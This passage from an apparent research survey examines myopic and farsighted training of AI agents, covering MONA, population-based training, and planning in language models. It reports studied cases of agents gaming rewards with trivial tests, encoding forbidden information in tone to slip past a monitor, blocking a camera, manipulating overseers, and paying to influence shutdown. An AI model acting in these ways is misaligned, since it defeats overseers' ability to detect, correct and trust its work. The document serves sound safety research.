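An agent might also generalise to a longer-term goal than its training rewarded. Suppose a warehouse robot receives a point for each box it puts on the right shelf. It could come to want the points, or to want the warehouse to be tidy next week. Training doesn't distinguish between these goals as long as they favour the same action at every step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that a model given a "character" by its developers might pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. They present this as a limitation of their method and don't test it.

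### Selection among short-sighted learners

A process outside the learner can also make it farsighted. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* with learners that had a discount factor of 0. They were concerned with systems that can change the data they will later face. A news recommender, for example, can improve its accuracy by learning what its readers like or by making them more predictable.

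Their simplest test resembles the button game. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting adds 1/2 to the agent's reward now and subtracts 1 at the next step. An agent that always defects gets −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The designer wants a myopic agent, so an agent passes the test if it defects.

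Each learner stored a single number that determined its probability of defecting. A policy gradient method adjusted this number using only the immediate reward. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common technique that runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate.

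The comparison between learners favours those that cooperate, while each learner's own updates push it towards defection. A learner that cooperates with probability p at every step earns an average reward of (p − 1)/2, which rises with p. Within a single step, however, its previous action is already fixed, so raising p only lowers the reward.

The learners almost always passed without the outer loop but often failed with it, especially in large populations with short intervals between rounds of copying. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and frequent copying spreads that learner's policy before the learner's own updates can undo it.

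The outer loop has this effect partly because it measures performance over a longer period. When Krueger and colleagues used an outer loop that added up the rewards of each interval, cooperation appeared only if intervals were longer than one step. But population-based training produced cooperation even with intervals of a single step. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so it tends to have a higher reward whenever the outer loop measures it.

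This correlation can mislead a learner even without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues also tested Q-learning with a discount factor of 0, which here amounts to averaging the immediate rewards of each action. The agent chose the action with the higher average, except on one step in ten, when it chose at random. If each action had followed cooperation half the time, defecting would have averaged 0 and cooperating −1/2. But the agent tended to repeat its previous action, so defection mostly followed defection and cooperation mostly followed cooperation.

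In 10 of 30 runs, the agent kept cooperating most of the time, with both averages near −0.07. In the other runs it learned to defect. Lasting cooperation also required the agent to start with one defection and its reward of −1/2 already in memory, and with cooperation as its previous action. From an ordinary start, the agent always learned to defect. These agents did not reason about their past selves, but the link between their successive choices affected them much as superrational reasoning would.

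As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to whichever learner arrives next. Swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without an outer loop, except in small populations with very short intervals, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

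Context swapping failed in a more complicated simulation of news recommendation. In the simulation, showing readers an article increased their interest in similar articles, and readers who liked what they saw used the service more. Over 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers more. When recommenders were compared at the same accuracy, the extra change appeared only above about 60% accuracy. Krueger and colleagues believe context swapping suits this setting badly because the audiences drift apart, and a recommender that has learned one audience is then moved to another.

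The simulation is built to shift its readers under any training method, so we can't use it to estimate how much real recommenders shift theirs. The prisoner's dilemma result is more general. Any outside process that compares whole policies by their results can favour foresight, such as a developer training several models and keeping the one that performs best over a month.

### Approval in place of later rewards

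A drawback of purely myopic training is that most useful work involves steps that bring no immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which trains on one step at a time but adds an overseer's judgement of how useful each action will be later.

For an action a in state s, the two approaches maximise different quantities:

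Ordinary reinforcement learning: E[ r + γV(s′) ]

MONA: E[ r ] + approval(s, a)

V(s′) is the value of the next state, which an ordinary learner estimates from the rewards that follow. Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, made without observing its results. Approval can come from a person, a written rule or another model. The agent's foresight is then limited to plans that make sense to the overseer.

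In the two-step example from the first section, option A gives a reward of 3, while B gives a reward of 1 and leads to a choice between 5 and 0. An overseer who sees that the 5 will be available gives B an approval of 5, and the agent picks B. An overseer who overlooks the second choice gives B an approval of 0, and the agent picks A. Training will never correct this mistake, no matter how often the agent tries B and collects the 5.

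Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the value of the next state under an optimal policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If approval comes from an expert's policy instead, the agent does at least as well as the expert in every state, because picking the best action on the assumption that the expert will take over afterwards is one round of policy improvement. Suppose the expert picks B, which gives a reward of 1, and then tosses a coin between 5 and 0, for an average total of 3.5. The expert's approval of B is 2.5, so the agent also picks B, but it then takes the 5 because that reward is immediate, for a total of 6.

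The MONA paper also analyses which variables an agent could benefit from influencing. An ordinary learner can benefit from influencing any later state or reward, while a MONA agent can benefit only from influencing the present state, reward and approval. The MONA agent therefore has no incentive to set up a hack for later, but it may still have an incentive to make its present action look better to the overseer than it is.

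### What the MONA experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments. In the two that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the first.

In the first environment, the model solves short programming problems. For each problem, it writes ten tests and then a solution. A separate copy of the model grades each test for being valid and correct, but ignores whether the tests cover the whole problem. The solution earns a score for the share of the tests it passes, minus a small penalty for length. The model was prompted to behave like a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.

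The hack is to write correct tests that are trivially easy. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both get full marks for correctness, which contributes 0.1 to the total, and the model's code would pass 70% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. If we ignore the length penalty, the first step receives the following credit:

| Tests | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
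| Thorough | 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Trivial | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 | 0.1 |

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, each test used a list that was already in order, and the solution returned its input unchanged. Later, the agent's solutions often returned a constant. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training reached a higher measured reward, but MONA did better on high-quality tests that the agents never saw.

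The table also shows a limit of this result. MONA gives no advantage to either trivial or thorough tests, so its agents presumably kept writing varied tests because the model did so before training. The method removed a pressure towards bad behaviour but relied on the model already having reasonable habits.

In the second environment, the model summarises a loan application, then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. A monitor penalises any mention of the applicant's nationality. In the artificial data, nationality always predicts the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predict it 70% of the time. A correct decision earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns −1, so the best average reward without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

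Agents given ordinary training scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. They had learned to hide nationality in the tone of their summaries. One Welsh applicant had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, which the summary presented as a very low debt-to-income ratio. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality to English, the summary emphasized how little disposable income remained. Swapping the nationality labels greatly reduced these agents' performance, which confirms that their decisions depended on nationality. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and the swap didn't affect them.

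The ordinary agents seem to have learned this hack in stages. Early in training, a frozen copy of the original model could use the agents' summaries almost as well as the agents could, so they were exploiting the way any reader would respond to a negative tone. Later, the agents' own decisions were much better than the frozen copy's, which suggests that they had developed a private code between the two steps. The monitor had surprisingly little effect. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign and rewarded mentions of nationality, but the agent still hid the information in its tone.

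The third environment is a small grid where the agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in and receive a reward of 1 for each, with a penalty of only 0.01 for each extra step. Here the approval came from the values of a policy that does the task as intended, sometimes with random noise added.

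With this approval, a MONA agent pushed one box into the hole and left the camera alone. This took several steps, but the agent's training never credited any step with a later reward, so it is a direct case of myopic training producing farsighted behaviour. Agents with a longer optimisation horizon learned to block the camera. When training started with an agent that always blocked the camera, MONA returned it to the intended behaviour, so the method can remove the hack as well as keep agents from discovering it.

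The grid also allowed the horizon to vary between one step and the full episode. With noisier approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon at which they performed well without blocking the camera. The safe range of horizons was wider when blocking took more boxes. However, a longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a simple problem in which looking one step ahead earns 91 and looking two steps ahead earns −91.

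A fourth experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and could have made large profits by taking turns to win for a penny. Farquhar and colleagues expected agents to learn this strategy under ordinary training but not under MONA. The ordinary agents experimented with it, and some used the size of their opening bids to signal how much they could pay. But they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as the MONA agents did. The researchers suspect that their learning setup was at fault.

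### When approval depends on outcomes

An overseer could make approval more accurate by checking what an action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan environment. For each summary, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision was used as the summary's approval. Training still optimized only one step at a time, but the agent learned the hack again, writing summaries whose tone steered the frozen copy towards the rewarded decision for each nationality.

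Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank sources of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest overseer approves only actions that would help with a plan the overseer could carry out, but this also limits the agent most. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful an action will be in the agent's hands. Approval depends most on outcomes when the overseer waits for the whole episode to finish and scores each action by the final result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

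Consulting a better forecaster doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the overseer sets up a prediction market on whether a loan summary will earn a high reward. Traders may notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer then approves the summary without learning why the traders predicted this.

### The case against myopic training

Richard Ngo, whom Farquhar and colleagues cite as a critic of myopic optimisation, doubts that it makes agents much safer. One of his arguments is mathematical. Let M(s, a) be any approval score, with the immediate reward already included. An ordinary learner has the same best policy if we give it the reward

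R = M(s, a) − γ max over b of M(s′, b)

where b ranges over the actions available in the next state. In the two-step example without discounting, M is 3 for A, 6 for B, and 5 or 0 for the second choice. The formula gives A a reward of 3 and B a reward of 6 − 5 = 1, which are the original rewards. Every myopic training scheme therefore has a farsighted twin with the same ideal result. If planning helps an agent score well in one, it should help in the other.

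Defenders of myopic training accept the equivalence but point out that it assumes perfect scores and perfect learning, and that mistakes spread differently under the two schemes. Suppose a designer accidentally puts a reward of 10 on a worthless state three steps away. With γ = 0.9, an ordinary learner values that state at 7.29, so the mistake affects its choices before it gets there. If an overseer accidentally gives one action 10 points too much approval, a myopic agent takes that action when it is available but has no reason to seek out chances to take it.

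This reply is strongest when mistakes are isolated. But if the overseer wrongly believes that some distant state is valuable, they will approve every step towards it, and the agent will go there just as an ordinary learner would. The disagreement is then about whether people judge actions only by predicting their consequences. Defenders think people also recognise bad behaviour directly, and would stop approving if they saw an agent seizing resources, whatever the goal. Ngo answers that an overseer who could notice this could also penalise it in an ordinary reward.

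Ngo also argues that approval leaves the overseer open to manipulation. *Open Problems with Myopia* adapts his example of an agent that plans a novel containing pro-AI propaganda. To judge the plan, the overseer needs to know how the novel will turn out. If they read the propaganda, or predict it in enough detail, it may persuade them to approve. If they avoid it, they will judge the novel less well. They could reject anything they can't assess, but the agent would then be limited to actions with easily explained benefits.

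The loan experiments support both sides. The agent manipulated the simulation when approval depended on a simulated decision, as Ngo's argument would predict, but not when the score was a judgement of the summary alone. But that judgement covered only whether the summary discussed nationality. An overseer who had to judge a long business plan would need to think much harder about its effects.

The remaining objection is that training agents on approval makes them less competent. If an agent sends an email, a myopic trainer has to judge it immediately, while an ordinary trainer can wait for the reply. This disadvantage grows when the agent knows more than the overseer. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Ngo notes that the programmers needed only a rule for who had won, but that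 to approve each good move in advance, they would have had to understand the game better than the program did. Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA would have had great difficulty finding that move.

They reply that an overseer can recognise a good plan without having invented it, so an agent can still do better than its overseer. Training can also use slow and expensive judgements, including those of research teams or people with AI assistants. If such an overseer is more capable than the agent, the agent may become better than any unaided human without ever surprising the overseer. Ngo regards some of these schemes as promising, but doesn't see why their judgements should be used to train a myopic agent rather than as ordinary rewards.

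The experiments measure only part of this loss in performance. MONA's lower score in the loan task was the intended result, and the programs it wrote in the other task were better by the standard that mattered. In both tasks, the overseer already knew what good work looked like. A harder test would use a task where the best strategy looks wrong to the overseer, and would measure how much performance the agent loses by avoiding that strategy.

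Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect most reward hacking and should begin by improving their monitoring. They made an exception for any safety property where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable. They warn that training an agent against an imperfect monitor leaves behind the behaviour the monitor can't detect, much as a weak antibiotic leaves behind resistant bacteria.

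MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming task, an agent can read the tests and write code that lists the expected answers. Designers can guard against this by making each step small enough to judge, but Farquhar and colleagues don't know how small the steps would have to be for an agent far more capable than its overseer.

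## Foresight in language models trained one token or one turn at a time

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it on existing text, which is called pretraining. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the actual next token. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 2.30 when p is 0.1.

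Pretraining is similar to myopic training in that each prediction has its own loss. But the loss on later tokens also changes what the model computes at earlier ones, so pretraining isn't fully myopic.

### How later tokens train earlier computation

Most language models are transformers. A transformer processes every position with the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and stores its intermediate results for each position in lists of numbers called hidden states. When it works on the tenth token, it can read the hidden states of the first nine, so an early computation can lower the loss on a later token.

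For a text with two positions, the total loss is

ℓ₁(θ₁) + ℓ₂(θ₁, θ₂)

where θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the weights as they act at the first and second positions. Training follows the slope of this total, so the computation at the first position gets one signal from its own loss and another from the loss at the second. In a longer text, each position gets a signal from every later one.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, describe two ways in which early computation can help later tokens. In "pre-caching", the model computes something because it may help later, even though it is useless for the present token. In "breadcrumbs", what the model computes for the present token also happens to help later. To separate the two, they trained some models so that the computation at each position learned only from its own loss, not from the losses of later tokens.

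The first experiment used a task that rewards preparation. At each step the model receives a random number x and usually has to repeat it. With probability p, it must instead give the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. The sum is much easier to produce if the model already computed each sine when the number arrived. A small transformer with ordinary training learned to do this even when p was 0.01, which leaves a 90% chance that none of the next ten steps will need a given sine. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopically trained model and 1.26 for a model that always answers 0.

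Ordinary text gave a much smaller difference. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, from scratch in several ways:

| Version of GPT-2 | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Myopic training, but reading the ordinary model's earlier hidden states | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Myopic training raised the loss by 0.12, so the model gave the correct token about 11% less probability on (geometric) average. Removing all access to earlier positions raised the loss by 2.05. Most of what GPT-2 gains from earlier text therefore comes from breadcrumbs. The third row shows how much preparing for later tokens worsens prediction of the present one. A model that can rely on another model's preparation has a loss 0.02 lower, which corresponds to about 2% more probability on the correct token.

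The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size in the Pythia models, which ranged from 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. But these models had already had ordinary pretraining, and the texts were only 64 tokens long, so the results are a poor guide to how much a far larger model prepares over several pages.

### Preparing for a later token without sacrificing the present one

Pre-caching uses some of the model's capacity, but the model still predicts the present token as well as it can. A different kind of foresight would be to predict the present token less accurately to make later tokens easier to predict.

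Pretraining gives a model no reason to predict one token badly in order to make later tokens easier to predict, because the training program always supplies the real next token, whatever the model predicted. This practice is called teacher forcing. Suppose an ordinary word appears 10,000 times in the training text, and one of those times it comes before a strange symbol and a long row of the letter "a", which is very easy to predict. Giving the symbol a probability of 50% wouldn't make the row appear more often, and it would add about 0.69 to the loss on each of the other 9,999 occasions.

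*Steering Behaviour* (Murphy and Kinniment, 2022) uses this distinction to define myopia in language models. By this definition, a model is myopic if all its computation goes toward reducing the loss on the next token, and non-myopic if it can accept a higher loss on that token to do better over several tokens. A myopic model may still forecast later words, and often has to do so to predict the next token.

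The choice between "a" and "an" is an example. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model might assign a probability of 0.7 to "accountant", 0.1 to "auditor" and 0.2 to "bookkeeper" as the noun after the article. It should then give "an" a probability of 0.8. The model has to consider the word after next to work this out, but it does so only to predict the current token.

In the online discussion of *Steering Behaviour*, the commenter gwern used the same kind of example to argue that GPT-3 couldn't be myopic. GPT-3 preferred "a" when the text described a tiger, but the split between "a" and "an" was about 55 to 45 when it described an orangutan, perhaps because many writers get the article wrong. Gwern conceded that the two prompts were also worded differently, which made the comparison less clean. Others replied that inferring "orangutan" to choose the article sacrifices nothing.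 Both sides accepted that GPT-3 forecasts later words, but they disagreed about what "myopic" means.

Short-sightedness can also come from how tokens are chosen from the model's probabilities. Suppose the first word of a sentence is X with probability 0.6 or Y with probability 0.4. After X there are two equally likely endings, and after Y one ending has probability 0.9. A program that always picks the most probable token starts with X and produces a sentence with probability 0.30, while the most probable sentence starting with Y has probability 0.36. Beam search, which keeps several partial sentences and compares their total probabilities, would find the more probable sentence. As a participant in the same discussion pointed out, this removes most short-sightedness within a sentence without changing the model, and it is hard to believe this would make much difference to safety.

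### Planned words inside models

Finding a trace of a later word in a model's hidden states is weak evidence that the model is planning. When a model lists even numbers, an observer may be able to decode several later numbers, even though the model is only adding 2 each time. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, therefore set two conditions for planning. The model's internal representation of a later word must cause it to write that word, which they call forward planning. The representation must also cause the model to write preceding text that fits the word, which they call backward planning.

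They tested this with the "a" or "an" task on Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Auxiliary networks split each model's activity into "features", which ideally respond to one concept each. Features for words such as "accountant" were active before the models chose the article. Switching these features off made "an" less likely where the model had been right, and strengthening them fivefold made "an" more likely where the model had been wrong. Only the 14-billion model reliably chose "an" when it was correct, and the two smallest always chose "a". Representing the later word wasn't enough to make a model choose the right word before it. On a similar task, some of the smaller models could compute that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

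*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) tests whether a model's hidden state already predicts the following word when the model chooses the article. A simple linear calculation from that hidden state placed the following word among its top five predictions about 90% of the time at best, but did much worse on matched examples with random tokens.

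Rhyming verse requires a longer plan. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied this planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku in a 2025 Transformer Circuits Thread article. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line about hunger that ended in "like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, and they promoted the comparison that led up to the word. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the earlier words to fit. When they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time.

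That is good evidence of planning in one model, but outsiders can't repeat the experiment because the model is closed. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used a simpler method, called steering, on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They averaged a model's hidden states over first lines that rhymed with one sound, subtracted the average for another sound, and added the difference at a single token near the end of a new first line. In one example, Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards "-ight".

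To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final rhyme, then had the model complete the second line again. The original rhyme sound came back more often than chance in every model, so the line's earlier words carried information about the rhyme. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those also trained to follow instructions.

Hanna and Ameisen found much less backward planning in Qwen-3. When they steered the largest model towards a new rhyme, it produced that rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for rhymes without steering. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. Usually, the model started the second line with little planning and retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line only after it detected that the second was nearly over. In a minority of cases, a feature for a particular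 word, such as "night", was active slightly earlier in the 14-billion-parameter model, in time for it to write "in the night".

These findings are easier to reconcile if most planning covers only a few words. A model that settles on "night" three words before the end of the second line leaves the kind of trace Maar and colleagues found, without having shaped the whole line around that word. In Gemma2 9B, the components that carried the rhyme forward also mattered mostly towards the end of the line.

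Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, showed that a trace of a coming rhyme can be misleading, because the model may not use it. They tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a linear calculation could read the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break. They then replaced that hidden state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the second lines switched to the other rhyme, though with only five pairs of poems the margin of error runs from 48% to 78%. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none switched, because these models still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

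Changing the hidden state at that last word did alter the rhyme in all three. This is weaker evidence of a plan, because editing that state is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt. A model that looks back for a rhyme only when it needs one would respond in the same way.

Traces of other possible futures in a model are also hard to interpret. *Before the Choice* (2026) discusses work by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, who found information about correct continuations that the model didn't use. The model might have worked out the consequences of each option, or it might only represent how the parts of the problem are related. The researchers' decoding program might also have learned to reconstruct the alternatives itself.

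Model size clearly matters in these studies, but the results don't support a confident forecast. Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Gemma-3-27B, yet it didn't use the rhyme at the line break. The negative results for Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion weights can't rule out longer plans in the far larger models released in 2026. But even a clear plan for a rhyme wouldn't meet Murphy and Kinniment's definition of non-myopia, because human poets choose their words with the rhyme in mind, and a model that accurately predicts each word of their verse will write as though it did too.

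### An early test of behaviour

Murphy and Kinniment looked for a model that gives up something now to avoid trouble later. They asked models to choose at random between answers labelled A and B, where one answer was abusive or false and the other was a friendly greeting. The labels themselves are harmless, so a model that avoids the unpleasant answer's label might be anticipating having to write that answer next.

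They compared four base GPT-3 models with their InstructGPT versions, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful. Over 1,088 prompts, the base models showed almost no preference between the labels. Three of the four InstructGPT models leaned noticeably away from the label of the toxic answer, while the fourth, text-curie-001, didn't. A set of 1,122 control prompts, in which both answers were toxic or both were friendly, produced no comparable effect. The prompts combined about 32 pairs of answers with about 25 templates, so they are less independent than their number suggests.

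Murphy and Kinniment later realised that a myopic model could behave in the same way. The unpleasant answer is already in the prompt, right beside its label, and the model may have learned to avoid labels next to such text, which doesn't require predicting what it will write.

These models were also trained differently than the test assumed. Murphy and Kinniment expected non-myopia because they thought OpenAI had trained the models with rewards for whole replies. OpenAI then clarified that most of them had learned by imitating human demonstrations and highly rated replies. This kind of imitation doesn't require crediting earlier tokens for later rewards.

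A planned second experiment would compare two kinds of prompt. Some would let the model answer with only "A" or "B", while others would imply that it must repeat the full answer. A stronger preference in the second case would suggest that the model was avoiding the words it would have to write next.

A commenter in the online discussion objected that even this wouldn't isolate non-myopia. If a plain next-token predictor's prompt describes the text as a conversation with an AI that never says anything offensive, the predictor should make "A" less likely when an offensive sentence would naturally follow, because such a sentence doesn't fit the description. Developers could train a second model to imitate the first without the description, or train a third with rewards to produce the same behaviour. The commenter couldn't see why only the third should count as non-myopic when all three avoid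 the same token for apparently the same reason.

The reply was that the training differs, and that rewarding several tokens together makes non-myopic computation more likely. That may be true, but it uses the training to interpret the behaviour, when the experiment was supposed to show what the training had done. A behavioural test needs an independent measure of what the model gives up, which in pretraining could be the next-token loss. After training by reward, the model's probabilities are no longer meant to predict existing text, so choosing a low-probability token isn't necessarily a sacrifice.

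### Reward for one reply or for a whole conversation

After pretraining, developers often train a model on text it has written itself and reward the result. The model's first token then affects the tokens that follow, so an early mistake can make the rest of the text worse. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this kind of training may favor planning more strongly than pretraining does.

Suppose a model gives "an" a probability of 0.2 when the noun that should follow is "accountant". In pretraining, its loss on the article is 1.61, but the training program then supplies "an", and the model can easily predict "accountant". When the model generates its own text, it will usually produce "a" and then have to make a grammatical mistake or choose another word. If the reward is for the whole sentence, a low reward also counts against the choice of article.

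Training that rewards a single reply as a whole is farsighted with respect to tokens. If the reward comes at the end of a 2,000-token reply and there is no discounting, training credits the first token with the same reward as the last. The training is still myopic with respect to turns if the reward doesn't depend on anything after the reply.

For example, a user asks an assistant to shorten a report but doesn't say who will read it. The assistant can guess, or it can ask. Suppose that a rater scores each reply out of 10, with these average results:

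| First reply | Score | Score of the next reply | Credit for one reply | Credit for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortens the report on a guess | 6 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Asks who will read it | 2 | 9 | 2 | 11 |

Training on single replies favours guessing, while training on the whole conversation favours asking a question, as long as the discount factor per turn is above 2/3. Single-turn training would also favour asking if the rater foresaw how useful the question would be and gave it a 7. That rating would work much like the overseer's approval in MONA.

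If the trainer gives only one reward at the end of a long task, every action in a successful run gets credit, including the useless ones. Identifying which actions helped then requires comparing many runs.

The MONA experiments with Gemini 1.5 Flash (2025) compared the two schemes directly, and the model learned to prepare a hack only when later rewards counted. The tasks had only two steps, so we can't infer from the results how far ahead a model learns to prepare when a task has hundreds.

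Maar and colleagues' comparison of base and instruction-tuned models is less direct. The instruction-tuned models planned rhymes better, but they also rhymed better. Instruction tuning can combine imitation with rewards, so the improvement could come from either, or from practice at following requests. To test Hanna and Ameisen's suggestion, researchers would have to train copies of one model on the same material, some with credit for later tokens and some without, and look for backward planning in each.

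Even multi-turn training wouldn't select one of the three farsighted rules, because they coincide when the discount factor is constant.

### Choices between sooner and later rewards

In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026), researchers trained linear probes on Qwen3-32B's answers to questions about short-term and long-term options, which gave them a direction in the model's hidden states that separated the two. Adding or subtracting this direction shifted the model's choices on new questions towards later or sooner rewards. The researchers also tested this steering on choices between sums of money and on a travel-planning benchmark.

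If a small change to the hidden states can make the same model patient or impatient, its answer to one question about money is weak evidence of any stable discount function. It is even weaker evidence of which of the four rules the model follows. Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents with the same discount weights all give the same answer to a single choice between $100 now and $110 tomorrow. They differ only when there is a further choice to make and the discount weights have shifted by then.

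A repeated game gives more information. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* tests language models on the previous section's prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against its own previous action. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next step's reward by 1, so an exponential discounter cooperates if its discount factor γ is above 1/2.

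Now suppose the agent weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + 2t), so the weights are 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on. At the start, cooperating immediately is worth −1/2 + 1/3, a loss, while cooperating at the next step is worth −1/6 + 1/5, a small gain.

| Rule | What it does with these weights |
|---|---|
| Myopic | Always defects |
| Naive | Always defects, but always plans to cooperate from the next step on |
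| Sophisticated | Always defects, and expects to |
| Resolute | Defects once, then cooperates |

A model that always defects could therefore be following any of the first three rules. Raising the later gain from 1 to 2 would identify the myopic agent, because only it would still defect. The experimenter could then distinguish naive from sophisticated agents by returning the gain to 1 and offering to sell the agent a device that forces it to cooperate at the next step. A sophisticated agent would pay up to 1/30 for the device, while a naive agent would pay nothing because it expects to cooperate anyway.

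Language models pose an added problem because their training data includes a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma. A model may cooperate because cooperation is a common answer in those texts, or because the prompt suggests a thoughtful person who plans ahead. Unfamiliar payoffs and neutral action names would help, but they can't completely rule out imitation.

Training can change how a model makes choices over time. Cullen and colleagues (2026), for instance, trained Qwen3-8B and roughly halved the probability that it would pay to influence its own shutdown. But a model can become less willing to pay because its goals, its discounting or its decision rule changed.

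### Asking the model about its plan

Asking a model what it intends to do can mislead, because the model may form its answer only when asked. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) illustrates this with a guessing game. A user tells a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and to reply only "DONE". When the user later asks for the number, the model computes its answer from text that now includes the question, so it may say 7 without having settled on any number before. The paper calls the error of treating the answer as proof of an earlier choice "deferred commitment".

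The same applies to a model's statement that it had always intended to cooperate. To show that a plan existed at the start, researchers would have to find it in the model's hidden states at that point and show that changing it changes the later action. The studies of rhyme do this for a single line of verse.

A model's account of its own reasoning can also be wrong even when there is no reason to hide anything. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The Transformer Circuits Thread study found that it had instead estimated the sum, worked out the last digit separately, and combined the two results.

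A model can also look ahead by reasoning in writing before it acts. It can list the later choices, solve them from last to first and read the result when it acts. In the gym problem, a model could write that it won't feel like exercising and decide not to buy the membership, as a sophisticated agent would. It could also write down a plan to exercise and follow it later because the plan is still in its context, which would look resolute. More reasoning makes both possible, so we can't tell from better results which one the model uses. Reading the written reasoning may not settle this either. Maar and colleagues cite work in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote explanations that justified it.

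### Why long tasks don't identify the rule

A model that finishes a long task has taken many steps that fit together, but it may have chosen each one by a simple rule. For example, much programming work consists of running the tests, fixing the first failure and running them again. A model can do this for hours without considering anything beyond the next repair.

Longer tasks also require a lower error rate per step. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.99 and can't recover from errors, it completes a 50-step task about 61% of the time. At 0.999, it completes a 500-step task about as often. So a model can handle tasks ten times as long without any change in its foresight.

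A better test of foresight would use a task in which the best first step lowers the immediate score. Suppose a program passes 4 of 10 tests. Quick repairs would raise that number to at most 7. A rewrite would first lower it to 2, but would raise it to 10 if the model finished. A model that maximises the number of passing tests after each step chooses the repairs. A model that starts the rewrite is acting farsightedly, whether it worked out the consequences itself or learned from programmers who did.

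The farsighted rules differ if the model tends to abandon rewrites halfway, leaving 2 tests passing. If it finishes with probability p, the expected number of passing tests after a rewrite is 2 + 8p, which beats the repairs only if p is above 0.625. A naive model starts the rewrite regardless of its record. A sophisticated model with a poor record makes the repairs, and so gets the same score as a myopic model. A resolute model starts the rewrite and finishes it. Researchers would still have to find out why a rewrite was abandoned, because a model that changes its preference halfway and one that lacks the skill to finish both leave 2 tests passing.
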